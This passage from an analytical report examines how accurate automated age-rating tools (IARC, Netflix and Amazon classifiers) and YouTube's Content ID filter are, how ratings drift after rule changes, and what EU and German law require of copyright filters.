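| Spherex | 1,110 | 19 | 4 | 7 | 21% |
| Amazon | 3,907 | 22 | 5 | 2 | 23% |
| Accredited classifiers | 2,958 | 79 | 27 | 22 | 34% |

In the pilot's random audits, the Board changed the consumer advice in about two thirds of the cases where it agreed with the tool's rating. The department did not count these changes as mismatches when it calculated the 81% agreement rate. If it had, the tool would have matched the Board on both rating and advice only about 27% of the time, and an auditor who revoked every mismatched decision would have revoked about 73% of a random sample. So a tool that the department considered accurate would already have had a revocation rate close to the 83% that looks alarming now.

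This comparison is rough because the Board changed advice freely in the pilot, whereas it now revokes a decision over its advice only if it finds the advice misleading, incorrect or grossly inadequate. Most of the pilot's changes were minor, and the tool's advice was grossly wrong or misleading in only a small minority of cases. The tool had only about 43 phrases available, so it couldn't distinguish "fantasy violence" from other violence.

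### Why the table is not a ranking

The checkers did not choose the cases at random. This is the main reason we cannot conclude from the table that the film tools are more accurate than trained people, or that IARC is worse than both.

The Australian checks of IARC ratings are part of a worldwide monitoring programme that looks for risky material, such as first-person shooters, blood and gore, and simulated gambling. The Board notes that this targeting leads to more changed ratings than random selection would. For films and for accredited classifiers, the Board makes a general check and then examines a title thoroughly if the rating seems wrong, if someone has complained, or if the advice mentions something of particular public concern. The share of changed ratings in the last column therefore depends on how well the checkers spot suspicious cases, and it rises if they get better at this,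 even when the tool stays the same.

The Board made a general check of all 2,958 decisions by the accredited classifiers and a thorough check of 79. It changed 27 ratings, which is 34% of the thorough checks but only 0.9% of all the decisions. If the general check caught every wrong rating, the classifiers' error rate was 0.9%. If it missed any, the true rate was higher by an amount that can't be calculated from these figures.

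The Board cannot have watched all 2,958 titles, so the general check must usually be quicker than a viewing. A member reviews about 300 minutes of material a day, and the Board had the equivalent of 4.6 full-time members in 2024–25. If the average title lasted 90 minutes, watching them all would have taken one member nearly 890 working days, which is most of the Board's capacity for the year.

The same arithmetic gives a minimum error rate for IARC. If all the checked ratings dated from the same year, at least 2,192 of 394,619 ratings were wrong, or about 0.6%. There is no useful maximum because nobody checked the other 99% of ratings.

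Another problem is that the three shares for the film tools, though almost identical, are each based on only a handful of cases. Even if the Board had drawn its 22 Amazon titles at random, the five ratings it changed would be compatible with a true error rate anywhere between about 10% and 43%.

The material and the checkers also differ. IARC rates a huge number of small games, while accredited classifiers made many of their decisions for the launch of HBO Max in Australia, for which they rated 1,603 titles. Departmental staff do nearly all the IARC checks, and the Board checks the films itself. Checkers raised 86% of the IARC ratings they changed, whereas the Board lowered eight of the ten Netflix ratings it changed. IARC may be more lenient than Netflix's tool, or its checkers may look harder for games whose ratings are too low.

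The second explanation could also reconcile the recent figures with the pilot, in which developers erred on the side of caution. A random sample is mostly ordinary games whose developers have nothing to gain from a lower rating. Checkers who search for violent or gambling games with low ratings will find cases where the developer or the tool was too lenient. In a register of nearly 400,000 games, they can find thousands of these even if leniency is rare overall. But developers may also have become less cautious since 2016, and targeted checks cannot show which explanation is right.

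The Board's reports for 2022–23, 2023–24 and 2024–25 give conflicting evidence on whether the IARC tool improved. The share of checked decisions that the Board revoked rose from 69% to 73% and then 83%, which suggests that the tool was getting worse. But the share in which the rating changed fell from about 61% to 53% and then 47%, which suggests that it was getting better. The trends differ because revocations over advice alone grew from about 320 to 1,649. The Board had expected a new list of advice terms to reduce such revocations once the tools adopted it. The tool may have been slow to adopt the new terms, or the checkers may have become stricter about them. In either case, the increase is little evidence of whether the ages on the labels were right.

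In 2024–25 the Board itself checked 84 IARC decisions, nearly all because a publisher wanted a certificate for a boxed game. Unlike other recent checks, these were not prompted by suspicion. The Board revoked 66 of the decisions (79%), close to the 73% predicted from the pilot. This is only weak evidence, because boxed games are usually larger and more complex than the typical mobile game, and the Board doesn't say how many of the revocations changed the rating. But it does suggest that the revocation rate can be high even when suspicion doesn't prompt the checks.

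### When the human raters disagree

Disagreement among Board members partly explains why the agreement rate was no higher than 81%. The department noted in its evaluation that many Board decisions are not unanimous and that members reach them by compromise or majority. The official rating of a borderline game may therefore depend on who was on the panel.

Suppose that 60% of potential Board members would rate a game M and 40% would rate it PG. A panel of three that decides by majority would choose M about 65% of the time, and two such panels would give the game the same rating only 54% of the time. No tool could reliably match the panel on this game, because the panel's rating is partly a matter of chance. If a tenth of games were like this and everyone agreed about the rest, the best possible tool would match the panel on about 96% of games.

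So the right benchmark for a tool is the rate at which two independent panels agree. The pilot could not measure this, because each game received only one official rating. The department could have roughly estimated it by counting how often the Director overruled the officer, but the Director had the officer's recommendation before deciding, so the two judgments were not independent.

Disagreement among members is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Borderline games alone could account for the pilot's 19% of mismatches only if more than half of all games were as finely balanced as the one in the example. That is implausible if most games on the register are simple and rated G. The department also traced many mismatches to particular causes, such as a wrongly ticked box or an advertisement. If the officer knew the tool's rating before playing, the 81% agreement rate may be somewhat too high.

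The Board tries to keep its decisions consistent. In 2022–23, its Deputy Director reviewed every draft decision, and the members met 21 times to discuss recent cases and standards. But seven members left that year, most of them because they had reached the seven-year limit on their service. The law also requires the government to consider whether the Board's members broadly represent the community, and a representative group will probably disagree more than specialists with the same training. Some inconsistency may therefore be unavoidable if ratings are to reflect public opinion.

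This makes the accredited classifiers a valuable comparison, even though the present figures aren't enough to rank them. A tool that agreed with the Board 81% of the time would look respectable if a random audit found that the accredited classifiers agreed with the Board 85% of the time, but poor if they agreed 97% of the time.

### What a new random audit would take

The Board's reports for 2022–23 to 2024–25 give no separate result for a random sample, so they provide no recent figure to compare with the pilot's 81%. In 2022–23, the Board said it checked both targeted and randomly selected decisions, but it reported the results together. In the next two years, it listed only risk factors, such as complaints and media attention, as influences on which decisions it checked.

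Figures from other IARC members would help, since they rely on the same questionnaire. The department planned to compare its pilot with audits by the other rating authorities but could not obtain them, even though Australia had a seat on the coalition's board.

A new random audit of IARC ratings would need little extra work. Departmental staff checked 4,537 games in 2024–25, more than ten times the size of the pilot's random sample. If they chose a tenth of those games at random, they could repeat the pilot every year and still spend most of their time on risky games. Targeted checks protect children better because they find more wrong ratings for the same effort. But the Classification Board's *Classification 25–26 corporate plan on a page* also lists monitoring the accuracy of industry ratings as a task, and this requires some random checks.

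Films would take longer to audit. The Board's 64 checks of Netflix ratings in 2022–23 took 14,240 minutes, an average of about three and three-quarter hours each, because many titles are series. At 300 minutes a day, one member would need about 300 working days to check a random sample of 400. A sample of 100 would take about 75 days and would measure an error rate of around 20% to within eight percentage points. That is too imprecise to distinguish between two similar tools, but it would show whether a tool was wrong about one title in ten or one in three.

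## How ratings go out of date after a tool is approved

The Australian audits compared each rating with the game and the rules as they stood when the officer played. A rating goes out of date when it no longer matches what an examiner would decide today. This happens because the authority changes its standard, the developer changes the game, or the tool's owners change its questions or rules. Each cause needs a different remedy. If the standard changed, the authority may be able to recalculate ratings from answers it already holds. If the game changed, somebody has to answer the questions again. If a revision of the tool introduced the error, the owners have to repair the tool.

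### When the standard changes

Germany was early to include chats, purchases and loot boxes (paid packs with random contents) in its age ratings. USK's examiners began to consider these risks in January 2023, after the legal reform of 2021. According to Steininger, the editor-in-chief of GamesMarket, USK's advisory board then made this practice part of its guiding criteria from January 2025. The criteria also cover excessive use, data transfers to third parties and problematic advertising.

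Steininger reports that about a third of all games have received a higher rating as a result. This probably means a third of the games with such risks, because the industry association's figures for 2024 imply about one in ten of all games. Even at that lower share, a tool that still applied the 2022 criteria would have given too low a rating to about a tenth of the games that USK's panels saw.

PEGI announced similar criteria in March 2026. Certain features now set a minimum age rating, even if the rest of the game is harmless. The table is based on VGC's *EA Sports FC and Pokémon Go age ratings bumped to 16* (2026).

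| Feature | PEGI rating |
|---|---|
| Rewards for returning, such as daily quests | At least 7 |
| Penalties for not returning | At least 12 |
| Offers limited by time or quantity | At least 12 |
| Paid random items, such as loot boxes | 16, sometimes 18 |
| NFTs or other blockchain mechanisms | 18 |
| Online communication with no way to block or report | 18 |

Better Internet for Kids' *Online meeting with PEGI* (2026), the notes of a briefing for child safety organisations, gives some of the reasoning. PEGI considers pressure to pay unacceptable for younger children, and thinks they don't understand why a game would take something away because they stayed offline. Academics told PEGI that there was no hard evidence of harm from loot boxes, but it still set the rating at 16. A PEGI 3 label given to a game with loot boxes in 2024 was therefore not necessarily an error at the time, since PEGI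 decided to be more cautious only later.

On 1 June 2026, PEGI applied the new criteria to its traditional procedure, in which examiners play the game. The IARC route is adopting them more slowly because they come with version 11 of the questionnaire, which stores are introducing gradually, according to PEGI (2026). PEGI also says its administrators may correct ratings by hand until all stores have switched. Until then, two games with the same loot boxes could get different ratings on the same day because their developers used different stores. Manual correction can catch some of these cases, but Better Internet for Kids puts the current volume at about 1,500 licences a day.

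PEGI originally planned to give an existing game a new rating only if an update to its content warranted one, according to the law firm Reed Smith. By June, it had decided to reclassify some existing games from 1 October. It said it wanted to keep ratings from becoming inconsistent over time, according to 焦生肉 (2026), in *「ガチャ」入りゲームは16歳以上対象に…！欧州PEGI、既存作品も順次更新*. Digital-only games rated PEGI 3, 7 or 12 now move to 16 if they sell random items. Pokémon Go and Mario Kart Tour were among the first.

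PEGI assumes, however, that games on disc have a natural life cycle, and sees little point in re-rating FIFA 23 when FIFA 27 is about to appear. In October, *EA Sports FC 27 Gets PEGI 16* (Kicevski, 2026) found that FC 27 has a PEGI 16 rating while FC 25, two editions older, still has a PEGI 3, although PEGI lists paid random items for both. PEGI's approach to older games presumably explains the difference. A parent comparing the labels could easily conclude that the older game is more suitable for a small child.

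PEGI can update ratings for loot boxes because it has clear information about which games contain them. It has no record of which games pressure players to return, so it cannot tell which older games should move to 7 or 12 for that reason. An authority that wants to be able to update its ratings should record more features than its current rules need.

### Australia's gambling rules and the jump in R 18+ ratings

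Australia changed its standard for rating games on 22 September 2024. Games with purchasable loot boxes must now be rated at least M, and games with simulated gambling, such as casino games, must be rated R 18+. The number of R 18+ ratings from the IARC tool nearly quadrupled that year, according to Classification Board figures.

| Rating | 2023–24 | 2024–25 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| G | 197,866 | 201,712 | +3,846 |
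| PG | 131,939 | 114,909 | −17,030 |
| M | 48,146 | 63,735 | +15,589 |
| MA 15+ | 7,118 | 6,157 | −961 |
| R 18+ | 1,944 | 7,501 | +5,557 |
| Refused classification | 547 | 605 | +58 |

The new rules very probably explain most of the rise, since the two ratings with new minimums, M and R 18+, are the two that rose sharply. The total number of ratings grew by only 2%, which would have added about 35 R 18+ ratings. An increase in violent games would probably have raised MA 15+ as well, but that category shrank. An increase in new casino games could explain the R 18+ figure on its own, but not why M grew by about as much as PG fell.

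Corrections by human checkers cannot explain the increase either. Checkers raised 1,892 IARC ratings in 2024–25. Even if all of them had gone to R 18+ and entered these counts, they would make up only about a third of the increase.

The rules applied for 282 days of that financial year. If the tool adopted them on the first of those days, and had issued R 18+ ratings at the previous year's pace until then, the rate rose from about 5 a day to about 25. A full year under the new rules should then produce roughly 9,100 R 18+ ratings. A more direct test would be to count how many of the 7,501 games have consumer advice about simulated gambling, which the National Classification Database publishes for each title. Daily counts would also help, because a rule change should cause a sudden jump in late September, whereas a change in the market would probably be gradual.

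The increases in M and R 18+ total about 21,000 ratings, or 5% of the year's decisions. If nobody had updated the tool, most of those ratings would have been too low, and its agreement with the Board would have fallen by around five percentage points without any change in the software or the developers' honesty. The figures cover only new decisions, so they show that the tool was updated to match the rules for new games, but not how many games it rated before September 2024 would now get a higher rating.

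The Board's own standards also change in smaller steps. In its report for 2023–24, the Classification Board undertook to review its benchmarks every year. To give companies stability, it would update the standards that industry tools use "biannually", which in context seems to mean every two years. The delay is reasonable because companies need time to reprogram their tools, but it means a tool can follow its instructions perfectly and still give a different rating from the Board's.

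More changes may follow. In a May 2026 submission, the Classification Board (2026) proposed considering minimum ratings for small in-game purchases, online chat, unmoderated user content and features that require players to return at set times. It also supported, in principle, a simpler way to update the classifications of existing titles, provided the Board approves each update.

### When the game changes

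Unlike a film, an online game may get new content every few weeks after its release. PEGI estimates in its slides that mobile stores hold several hundred thousand games, many of them continually updated, and that platforms for user-made games hold several million. Roblox, one of the largest of these platforms, will soon adopt IARC, according to Better Internet for Kids.

Suppose a developer releases a farming game without purchases, answers the questionnaire truthfully, and correctly receives a PEGI 3 rating. A year later, an update adds a shop that sells mystery crates. The rating is now wrong, but the rating record hasn't changed. The authority will learn of the update only if the developer fills in the questionnaire again, someone complains, or an examiner happens to play the game. The developer knows about the update before anyone else, but reporting it would raise the game's rating from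 3 to 16 under the new criteria.

PEGI accepts that online games need to be reviewed again, but its slides give no figure for how often updates make ratings wrong. Even a low rate would add up. If 2% of games a year gained a feature that called for a higher rating, and nobody corrected the labels, almost 10% would be out of date after five years. An annual audit of new ratings would miss these errors because it would check each game only when its rating was new.

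Some content also appears only some of the time. The Australian officers had trouble with advertisements that differed from one play session to the next, and seasonal events cause the same problem. If the farming game sells its crates only in December, an examiner who plays it in March will find nothing wrong. Asking the developer what the game can show over a whole year would be more useful than playing it twice.

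### When the tool changes

IARC's members can revise the shared questionnaire and their own rating rules separately. If Australia wants a stricter rating for a feature that the questionnaire already covers, it only needs to change its own rules. But if the questionnaire doesn't distinguish a casino game from a story set in a casino, a new question has to be added for all the members, and each may have to rewrite its rules to use the answers.

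A revision meant to fix one problem can cause errors elsewhere. Suppose IARC splits one question about gambling into two, one about gambling themes and one about simulated bets. Developers who used to tick the single box may now tick neither, because on reading each question they think the other one covers their game. Their games would then get lower ratings, even if the rules that turn answers into ratings were flawless. A rule table changes only when somebody edits it, but an AI judge's labels can shift whenever its maker releases a new version of the model.

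Under Australian law, a tool stays approved unless the minister revokes its approval. The Board's report for 2024–25 describes only one approval, that of Amazon's new tool. The number of R 18+ ratings from IARC nearly quadrupled in the same year, apparently under its existing approval. A revised tool therefore seems to need no new approval, though the minister could presumably require one as a condition of approval.

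In Germany, the KJM may leave up to three years between reviews of a recognised tool. IARC has reached version 11 since its launch in 2013, or about one new version every 14 months if it numbers them consecutively. At that rate, the KJM could recognise one version and not examine the tool again until two or three versions later.

Requiring full approval for every revision would also keep outdated versions in use for longer. If an authority took a year to examine version 11, version 10 would stay in use for another year. A better rule would depend on how many ratings a revision changes. The owner could run each new version on a fixed set of past cases and report the number of changed ratings. The authority could then require a new examination if that number exceeds a limit or if the changes have no announced reason.

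### Balatro: 3, 18, then 12

*Balatro* is a card game in which players build poker hands to score points. Its PEGI rating went from 3 to 18 and then to 12 within about a year, although the poker theme had been in the game from the start.

- **October 2023.** The publisher, Playstack, received an assurance after an appeal that the game had no gambling themes. That is Playstack's account, as quoted in Nintendo Life's *Balatro removed from European Nintendo eShops due to ratings switch* (2024).
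- **27 February 2024.** The UK Xbox store still showed a PEGI 3, according to PC Gamer's *Poker themed deckbuilder Balatro gets delisted from some stores*. The American rating rose at about the same time from Everyone to Everyone 10+, with a note about gambling themes.
- **Around 1 March 2024.** PEGI raised its rating to 18 for "prominent gambling imagery". The game disappeared from Nintendo's Switch store in parts of Europe, Australia and New Zealand, but Xbox and PlayStation continued to sell it, as Playstack told The A.V. Club's *Balatro Delisted from Some Digital Storefronts Following Rating Change; Developer Responds*.
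- **Later in 2024.** The game returned to the European Switch store while Japanese players were still waiting for it, according to GoNintendo's *Balatro temporarily removed from Switch eShops in Europe*. Germany's USK rated it 12 during the year.
- **February 2025.** PEGI's independent Complaints Board changed the 18 to a 12 after an appeal by Fireshine Games, the publisher of a special edition.

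Balatro's PEGI 3 rating came through IARC. A PEGI representative told GamesIndustry.biz (*Balatro runs into rating trouble*, 2024) that the tool had generated the rating from the publisher's answers, and that PEGI changed it after "a substantial play test". The earlier appeal suggests that somebody had raised the question of gambling months before, which complicates this account. Playstack may have answered the questionnaire in good faith, relying on the assurance it says it received.

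Sales seem to have stopped only briefly, since Playstack said on 4 March that it expected the game back that week. Playstack believed that the jump from 3 to 18 had set off automatic safeguards in the stores. If so, the store software removed the game because an examiner had changed a rating set by other software, and no person at the store decided to remove it. The 18 rating lasted nearly a year, and printed copies still carried it after the appeal.

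The tool's rating had been wrong by PEGI's standard from the beginning, either because of the publisher's answers or because the questions did not capture what PEGI meant by gambling imagery. The first change was not drift, because neither the game nor the standard had changed. But an auditor who compared the label with the examiner's decision in March 2024 would have seen the same mismatch as in a case of drift.

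The 18 rating was also questionable, but software did not cause that problem. Kerr (2025), in *Balatro's contentious PEGI 18 rating has been amended*, quotes PEGI's rule at the time, under which any teaching or glamorisation of simulated gambling automatically meant an 18. *Balatro* explains poker hands, so the examiners applied the rule as written. The Complaints Board accepted that the game explains them but found that its "mitigating fantastical elements" justified a 12. *Luck Be a Landlord*, a game built around a slot machine, also went to 12 on appeal because it taught no gambling skills that a player could use elsewhere.

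PEGI only then changed its standard, asking its experts to write finer criteria that allow a 12 for some gambling themes and keep 18 for games that simulate casino gambling. By June 2026 it had completely overhauled the gambling criteria, according to Better Internet for Kids. *Balatro*'s developer, known as LocalThunk, had complained less about the 18 than about games with real gambling mechanics that were still rated 3. PEGI largely met that complaint when it reclassified loot box games in October 2026.

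### Monitoring for each kind of drift

The easiest check is to apply today's matrix to old questionnaires, such as all those from the past five years, and list the ratings that come out differently. This catches a change of standard across the whole register without anyone having to play a game. Comparing the list with the changes the authority meant to make can also reveal unintended changes in the tool. The check misses any feature that the old questionnaire did not cover, and it is only as accurate as the original answers.

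Somebody has to look at the games again to detect changes in them. The Australian department could draw some of its random checks from ratings that are one, three or five years old. An officer would play the current version of each game and fill in the questionnaire without seeing the developer's answers. Suppose a racing game has a G rating from 2023. If the old answers mention loot boxes and the current rules produce an M, the standard has changed. If the old answers mention none but the officer finds some, either an update added them or the developer's answers were wrong at the start. Only an archived copy of the original game, or a reliable record of its updates, could show which. The officer would still miss seasonal content and anything deep in a long game, and could not check games that are no longer in the store.

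The tool's owners can catch errors in a new version before anyone relies on it by running the old and new versions on the same few thousand sets of answers and explaining every difference. Because the answers are fixed, this test cannot show how developers will interpret a reworded question. To find that out, the owners could ask a sample of developers to complete both versions for the same game.

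Rating counts are useful as a warning sign. Australia's total rose by only 2% in 2024–25, and the effect of the gambling rules showed only in the breakdown by rating. But errors can cancel out in the counts. If a faulty update moved a thousand games from PG to M and another thousand from M to PG, the count for each rating would stay the same.

Complaints catch some of what these checks miss, and PEGI forwards the resulting decisions to its experts so that they can correct the criteria. This can work, as it did for *Balatro*, but that was a very popular game whose publishers were willing to appeal. A small developer may accept a rating that is too strict.

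## Copyright filters and what their dispute records show

Developers asked for only 13 rating checks in Australia's year-long IARC pilot, but YouTube users dispute millions of copyright claims a year. Nearly all of these claims come from Content ID, a filter that YouTube launched in 2007, the year the media company Viacom sued it for $1 billion over users' uploads. YouTube publishes how many claims the filter makes, how many uploaders dispute and how the disputes end. These figures don't reliably measure the filter's accuracy, because the party that made the claim also decides the dispute.

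### How Content ID makes a claim

A rights holder, such as a record label or film studio, gives YouTube a copy of the work, called a reference file, and lists the countries where it owns the rights. According to YouTube's guide for rights holders, software turns the file into a fingerprint and compares every new upload with it. The software also searches videos already on the site, starting with recent and popular ones. When it finds a match, it files a claim for the rights holder and carries out an instruction the rights holder chose in advance.

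YouTube's *Learn about Content ID claims* lists three instructions a rights holder can give: block the video, track its viewing figures, or monetise it by running advertisements and keeping the revenue or sharing some of it with the uploader. The instruction can differ by country, so a video might earn money for a label in France but be blocked in Japan. The one exception is that YouTube blocks vertical videos of one to three minutes that have an active claim, even if the rights holder chose to monetise them.

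Music is more complicated because a song usually involves two separate rights, one in the composition and one in the recording. Content ID first looks for the same recording. If it finds none, it compares the melody, which lets a music publisher claim a cover version sung at home. *Platform Governance and Automated Enforcement* (Arnórsson, Bechtold and colleagues, 2026, preliminary draft) describes this sequence and notes that YouTube does not require rights holders to enter a copyright's expiry date. A claim can therefore continue after the work has entered the public domain, unless the rights holder updates the entry or an uploader objects.

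The rights holder thus makes one decision in advance for a large number of videos that nobody at the company will watch, so the choice of reference files is very important. YouTube's *Content eligible for Content ID* prohibits reference files that contain public domain works, freely licensed recordings, karaoke versions or sound effects, and makes the rights holder responsible for avoiding wrong claims. When a news channel submitted public domain footage of a Mars rover, the filter claimed other channels' videos of the same footage, including NASA's own. The software had matched the pictures correctly, but the news channel had no exclusive right to them.

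### From dispute to lawsuit

A YouTube uploader who thinks a claim is wrong can dispute it. The claimant then has 30 days to release the claim or reinstate it, and the claim lapses if the claimant doesn't respond. After a reinstatement, the uploader can appeal, and the claimant has seven days to reply. At this stage the claimant can keep the claim only by filing a removal request under copyright law. If the request is valid, YouTube removes the video and gives the channel a copyright strike, and enough strikes can lead to the channel's termination.

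The uploader can still send a counter notification, a legal request to restore the video. YouTube forwards it to the claimant if it is complete and if the uploader has explained their right to use the material. The claimant then has ten business days to show that it has started legal action, or YouTube restores the video. Uploaders whose videos are blocked can skip the first dispute and go straight to an appeal.

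YouTube's *Dispute a Content ID claim* justifies letting the claimant review both the dispute and the appeal on the grounds that YouTube doesn't know who has licensed what and can't determine whether a use qualifies for an exception such as fair use. Fair use is the American rule that permits some unlicensed quotation, criticism and parody. YouTube's account of what it knows is fair, but under this arrangement an uploader can go through both stages without any neutral person considering the case.

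YouTube has published the number of claims that reached each stage for the second half of 2023.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Content ID claims | 1,016,137,305 |
| Disputes | 4,180,335 |
| Disputes that failed | 1,405,147 |
| Failed disputes that the uploader appealed | 84,665 |
| Appeals, including those that skipped the first dispute | 179,008 |
| Appeals that failed | 81,833 |
| Videos removed after a failed appeal | 13,486 |
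| Counter notifications | 2,996 |

About one claim in 339,000 led to a counter notification, the step at which the claimant must go to court or give up. Fewer than 1% of all counter notifications in that period led to a lawsuit. At these rates, a billion claims would lead to at most about 30 lawsuits.

Of the uploaders whose dispute failed, 94% did not appeal. Some presumably accepted that the claim was right, but others may have feared a strike, since the claimant must respond to an appeal by either dropping the claim or demanding the video's removal. Most failed appeals also ended without a removal, because the uploader cancelled the appeal or deleted the video first. The figures do not show how many uploaders gave up because they feared losing their channel rather than because they were persuaded.

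### Why the dispute rate does not measure accuracy

Content ID made about 2.5 billion claims in 2025, 14% more than in 2024, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*. It accounted for 99.48% of all copyright actions on YouTube, and most of its claims involved no human. Only 4,454 rights holders actively used it. Uploaders disputed 12.8 million claims, or 0.51%. They won 67% of those disputes and 75% of their appeals.

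People have drawn opposite conclusions from figures like these. Keller (2021), in *YouTube Copyright Transparency Report*, took the fact that uploaders won 60% of disputes in the first such report as evidence that overblocking is real. Wolters Kluwer's *YouTube's Transparency Report* found that the figures for late 2023 did not support concerns about overblocking, because abuse was a small share of all claims.

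Both readings are possible because YouTube does not publish how often uploaders dispute wrong claims, and the share of claims that are wrong cannot be calculated without that rate. Under the simplifying assumption that uploaders win exactly when the claim is wrong, 8.66 million of the disputed claims in 2025 were wrong and 4.18 million were right. The total number of wrong claims is then 8.66 million divided by the share of wrong claims that uploaders dispute. The table shows what that share would have to be for several possible error rates.

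| If this share of all claims is wrong | Wrong claims | Uploaders dispute this share of them |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 12.5 million | 69% |
| 5% | 125 million | 6.9% |
| 20% | 500 million | 1.7% |
| 40% | 1 billion | 0.9% |

Every row fits the published figures. An error rate of 0.5% would require most uploaders to contest a wrong claim, and one of 40% would require almost all of them to ignore it. The 0.5% rate seems too optimistic, because many uploaders have little reason to object. The owner of a holiday video that never earned anything may not care that a label now runs advertisements on it. An uploader who does care has to identify the right legal ground, wait up to 30 days and risk a strike.

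Uploaders may also win disputes when they are wrong. YouTube counts a dispute as won if the claimant releases the claim or lets it lapse. Arnórsson and colleagues cite a small study by Berkowitz in which 29 uploaders' disputes succeeded, eight because rights holders approved them and 21 because the 30-day response period expired. A label with millions of claims may ignore a dispute over a video that earns a few cents, even if its claim is valid. Conversely, a dispute fails if the claimant upholds the claim, even if the claimant doesn't own the copyright.

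So the 67% depends partly on the quality of the disputed claims and partly on the claimants' willingness to defend them. The disputed claims are also unrepresentative, since uploaders probably dispute the ones they expect to win. Uploaders could still win most disputes against a filter that was right 99.9% of the time if only those with good cases complained.

It is also hard to tell from dispute rates whether people or software make more accurate claims. In 2024, uploaders disputed 1.13% of claims that rights holders made by hand and 0.54% of automatic ones, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024*. People may make more mistakes than the software, or the difference may come from the videos they review. Rights holders use the manual tool for videos that Content ID did not match, which probably include more short or altered excerpts that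 uploaders can defend using.

The same problem affects a figure that Vydia, a music distributor, gave in its defence in 2026. One of its users had claimed videos by the folk singer Murphy Campbell, although the songs were in the public domain. Vydia released the claims and banned the user. Its spokesperson said that only 0.02% of its more than six million Content ID claims had been found invalid and called this "amazing" by industry standards, according to Daily AI News' *A folk musician became a target for AI fakes*. That is about 1,200 claims, and it leaves out any wrong claims that uploaders didn't recognise or didn't bother to report.

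### Testing the filter with known recordings

Arnórsson and colleagues avoided this problem by uploading recordings whose legal status they already knew. Their test videos were private and showed a blank screen, but Content ID still scanned them. One sample contained 4,000 commercial recordings under copyright. Another contained 790 recordings of old classical music that nobody is allowed to claim through Content ID, because the compositions are in the public domain and the performers released the recordings under free licences.

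| Sample | Claimed | Not claimed |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 protected recordings | 2,186 (55%) | 1,814 (45%) |
| 790 recordings that nobody may claim | 359 (45%) | 431 (55%) |

When Content ID claimed a protected recording, it identified the right work 97.9% of the time. For the classical recordings, it identified the right composition in 93% of claims but always the wrong performance. The software can confuse two orchestras playing the same notes, so it might identify a 1960s recording of a Bach suite as one that another artist made in 2010. The label behind the later recording then gets the claim.

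Other mistakes came from the information claimants supplied. Of the 417 claims on the classical recordings, 81 named an organisation called LatinAutorPerf. Some claims by it and its affiliates attributed a piece by Haydn, who died in 1809, to Bartók, who died in 1945. Arnórsson and colleagues consider this consistent with copyfraud, which means falsely claiming copyright in works that nobody owns.

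They also tested whether claims follow national borders, using 630 compositions that are still protected in the EU, some of which are in the public domain in the United States. For works in the US public domain, 49% of the claims still covered the United States. Rights holders seem to enter territories for a composer's whole catalogue rather than for each work, a problem that a better fingerprint would not help with.

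Content ID's low overall claim rate reflects which owners take part more than how well the software recognizes recordings. Content ID cannot claim a recording if its owner never submitted a reference file, and some owners may not want to. It claimed about 94% of recordings from the three major record companies, compared with 57% from other labels.

Old classical music is an unusually hard case and only a small part of what people upload, so the study does not show that 45% of Content ID's 2.5 billion claims are wrong. If 1% of all uploads with music resembled the classical sample and the rest resembled the protected one, about 0.8% of claims would be wrong. If 10% did, about 8.5% would be wrong. The study also left out fair use and licences, which account for many real disputes, and its uploads of both samples date from late 2023.

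An audit of claims would provide the missing error rate. Suppose YouTube randomly selected 1,000 claims from 2025 and independent copyright lawyers examined each one. If they found 50 wrong, the overall error rate would probably be between 4% and 6.5%, or very roughly 100 to 160 million wrong claims a year. The lawyers could also check the dispute records to see how often uploaders contested the wrong claims, which would make the existing figures far more informative in later years.

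Such an audit would be harder than playing a mobile game and checking its rating. The lawyers would need to see private licences, and they would sometimes disagree about whether a clip was a parody. Two of them should therefore judge each case independently, and YouTube should report the disagreements separately. Because more than 90% of claims only redirect money, the sample should include extra block claims, as the Australian pilot did with its rarer ratings. Measuring what the filter misses would require a separate sample of videos it did not claim.

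### How European law came to require filters

Brieske and Peukert explain in *Coming into Force, not Coming into Effect?* that under the EU directives of 2000 and 2001, platforms were generally not directly liable for infringing uploads unless they actively contributed to them. Article 17 of the 2019 Copyright Directive makes large sharing platforms liable unless they make their best efforts to obtain a licence, to keep out works that rights holders have identified to them, and to stop removed works from returning. It also requires that lawful uploads, including quotations and parodies, remain available.

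Poland asked the Court of Justice of the European Union to annul the duties to keep works out. It argued that algorithms would determine what was unlawful before anyone had seen the upload, and that they would block lawful content too. In *Poland v European Parliament and Council* (April 2022), the court rejected the challenge but agreed with part of Poland's argument. It accepted that the duties restrict freedom of expression. The IPKat's *What does the CJEU judgment in the Polish challenge to Article 17* (2022) notes that the court saw no current alternative to automatic recognition tools for meeting these duties.

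The CJEU accepted the restriction because the law came with safeguards. The most important concerns the filter's quality. As the court recalled in its press release, a system that might not "distinguish adequately between unlawful content and lawful content", and so could block lawful uploads, is incompatible with freedom of expression. The court also held that platforms cannot be required to block an upload if they would have to make their own legal assessment to tell whether it was unlawful.

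Fingerprint matching alone cannot meet this standard if the rights holder tells the platform to block every match, because 20 seconds of a film are identical in a pirated copy and in a critical review. A platform can reduce the problem by blocking only clear cases, such as an upload of the entire film, and leaving other matches online until somebody complains. But the court set no maximum error rate, so it is unclear how many lawful videos a filter may block and still distinguish "adequately". Without a random audit, a judge would also have little evidence of whether a filter exceeded such a limit.

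The ruling is mainly about blocking. Most Content ID claims leave the video online and divert its advertising revenue to the claimant, so a filter could pass the court's test and still send a lot of money to the wrong people. Grosse Ruse-Khan's *Automated Copyright Enforcement Online* focuses on monetisation because most of the debate has been about blocking.

### Germany's presumption for short excerpts

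Germany had already tried to translate the distinction between lawful and unlawful uploads into something that software can apply. Its Copyright Service Provider Act took effect on 1 August 2021, according to the German government. Under sections 9 and 10, a platform must presume that a small excerpt is lawful and keep it online until a complaint about it has been decided. The limits for each work are:

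- 15 seconds of film or video
- 15 seconds of audio
- 160 characters of text
- 125 kilobytes of a photograph or graphic

The upload must also combine the excerpt with other content and use less than half of the original work, although it may show a whole image. The uploader may earn only an insignificant amount from it. For a longer excerpt, the uploader can get the same protection by marking the use as legally permitted, for example as a parody.

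Suppose a hobby cook posts a one-minute video with 12 seconds of a pop song in the background. The filter recognises the song, but the platform has to leave the video up because the use is presumed to be permitted. If the label objects, it must file a complaint, which the platform has one week to decide. A rights holder that the platform considers trustworthy can have the video blocked during that week, but only after a person has checked it and concluded that the presumption is wrong. The presumption would not apply if the cook had posted the music alone.

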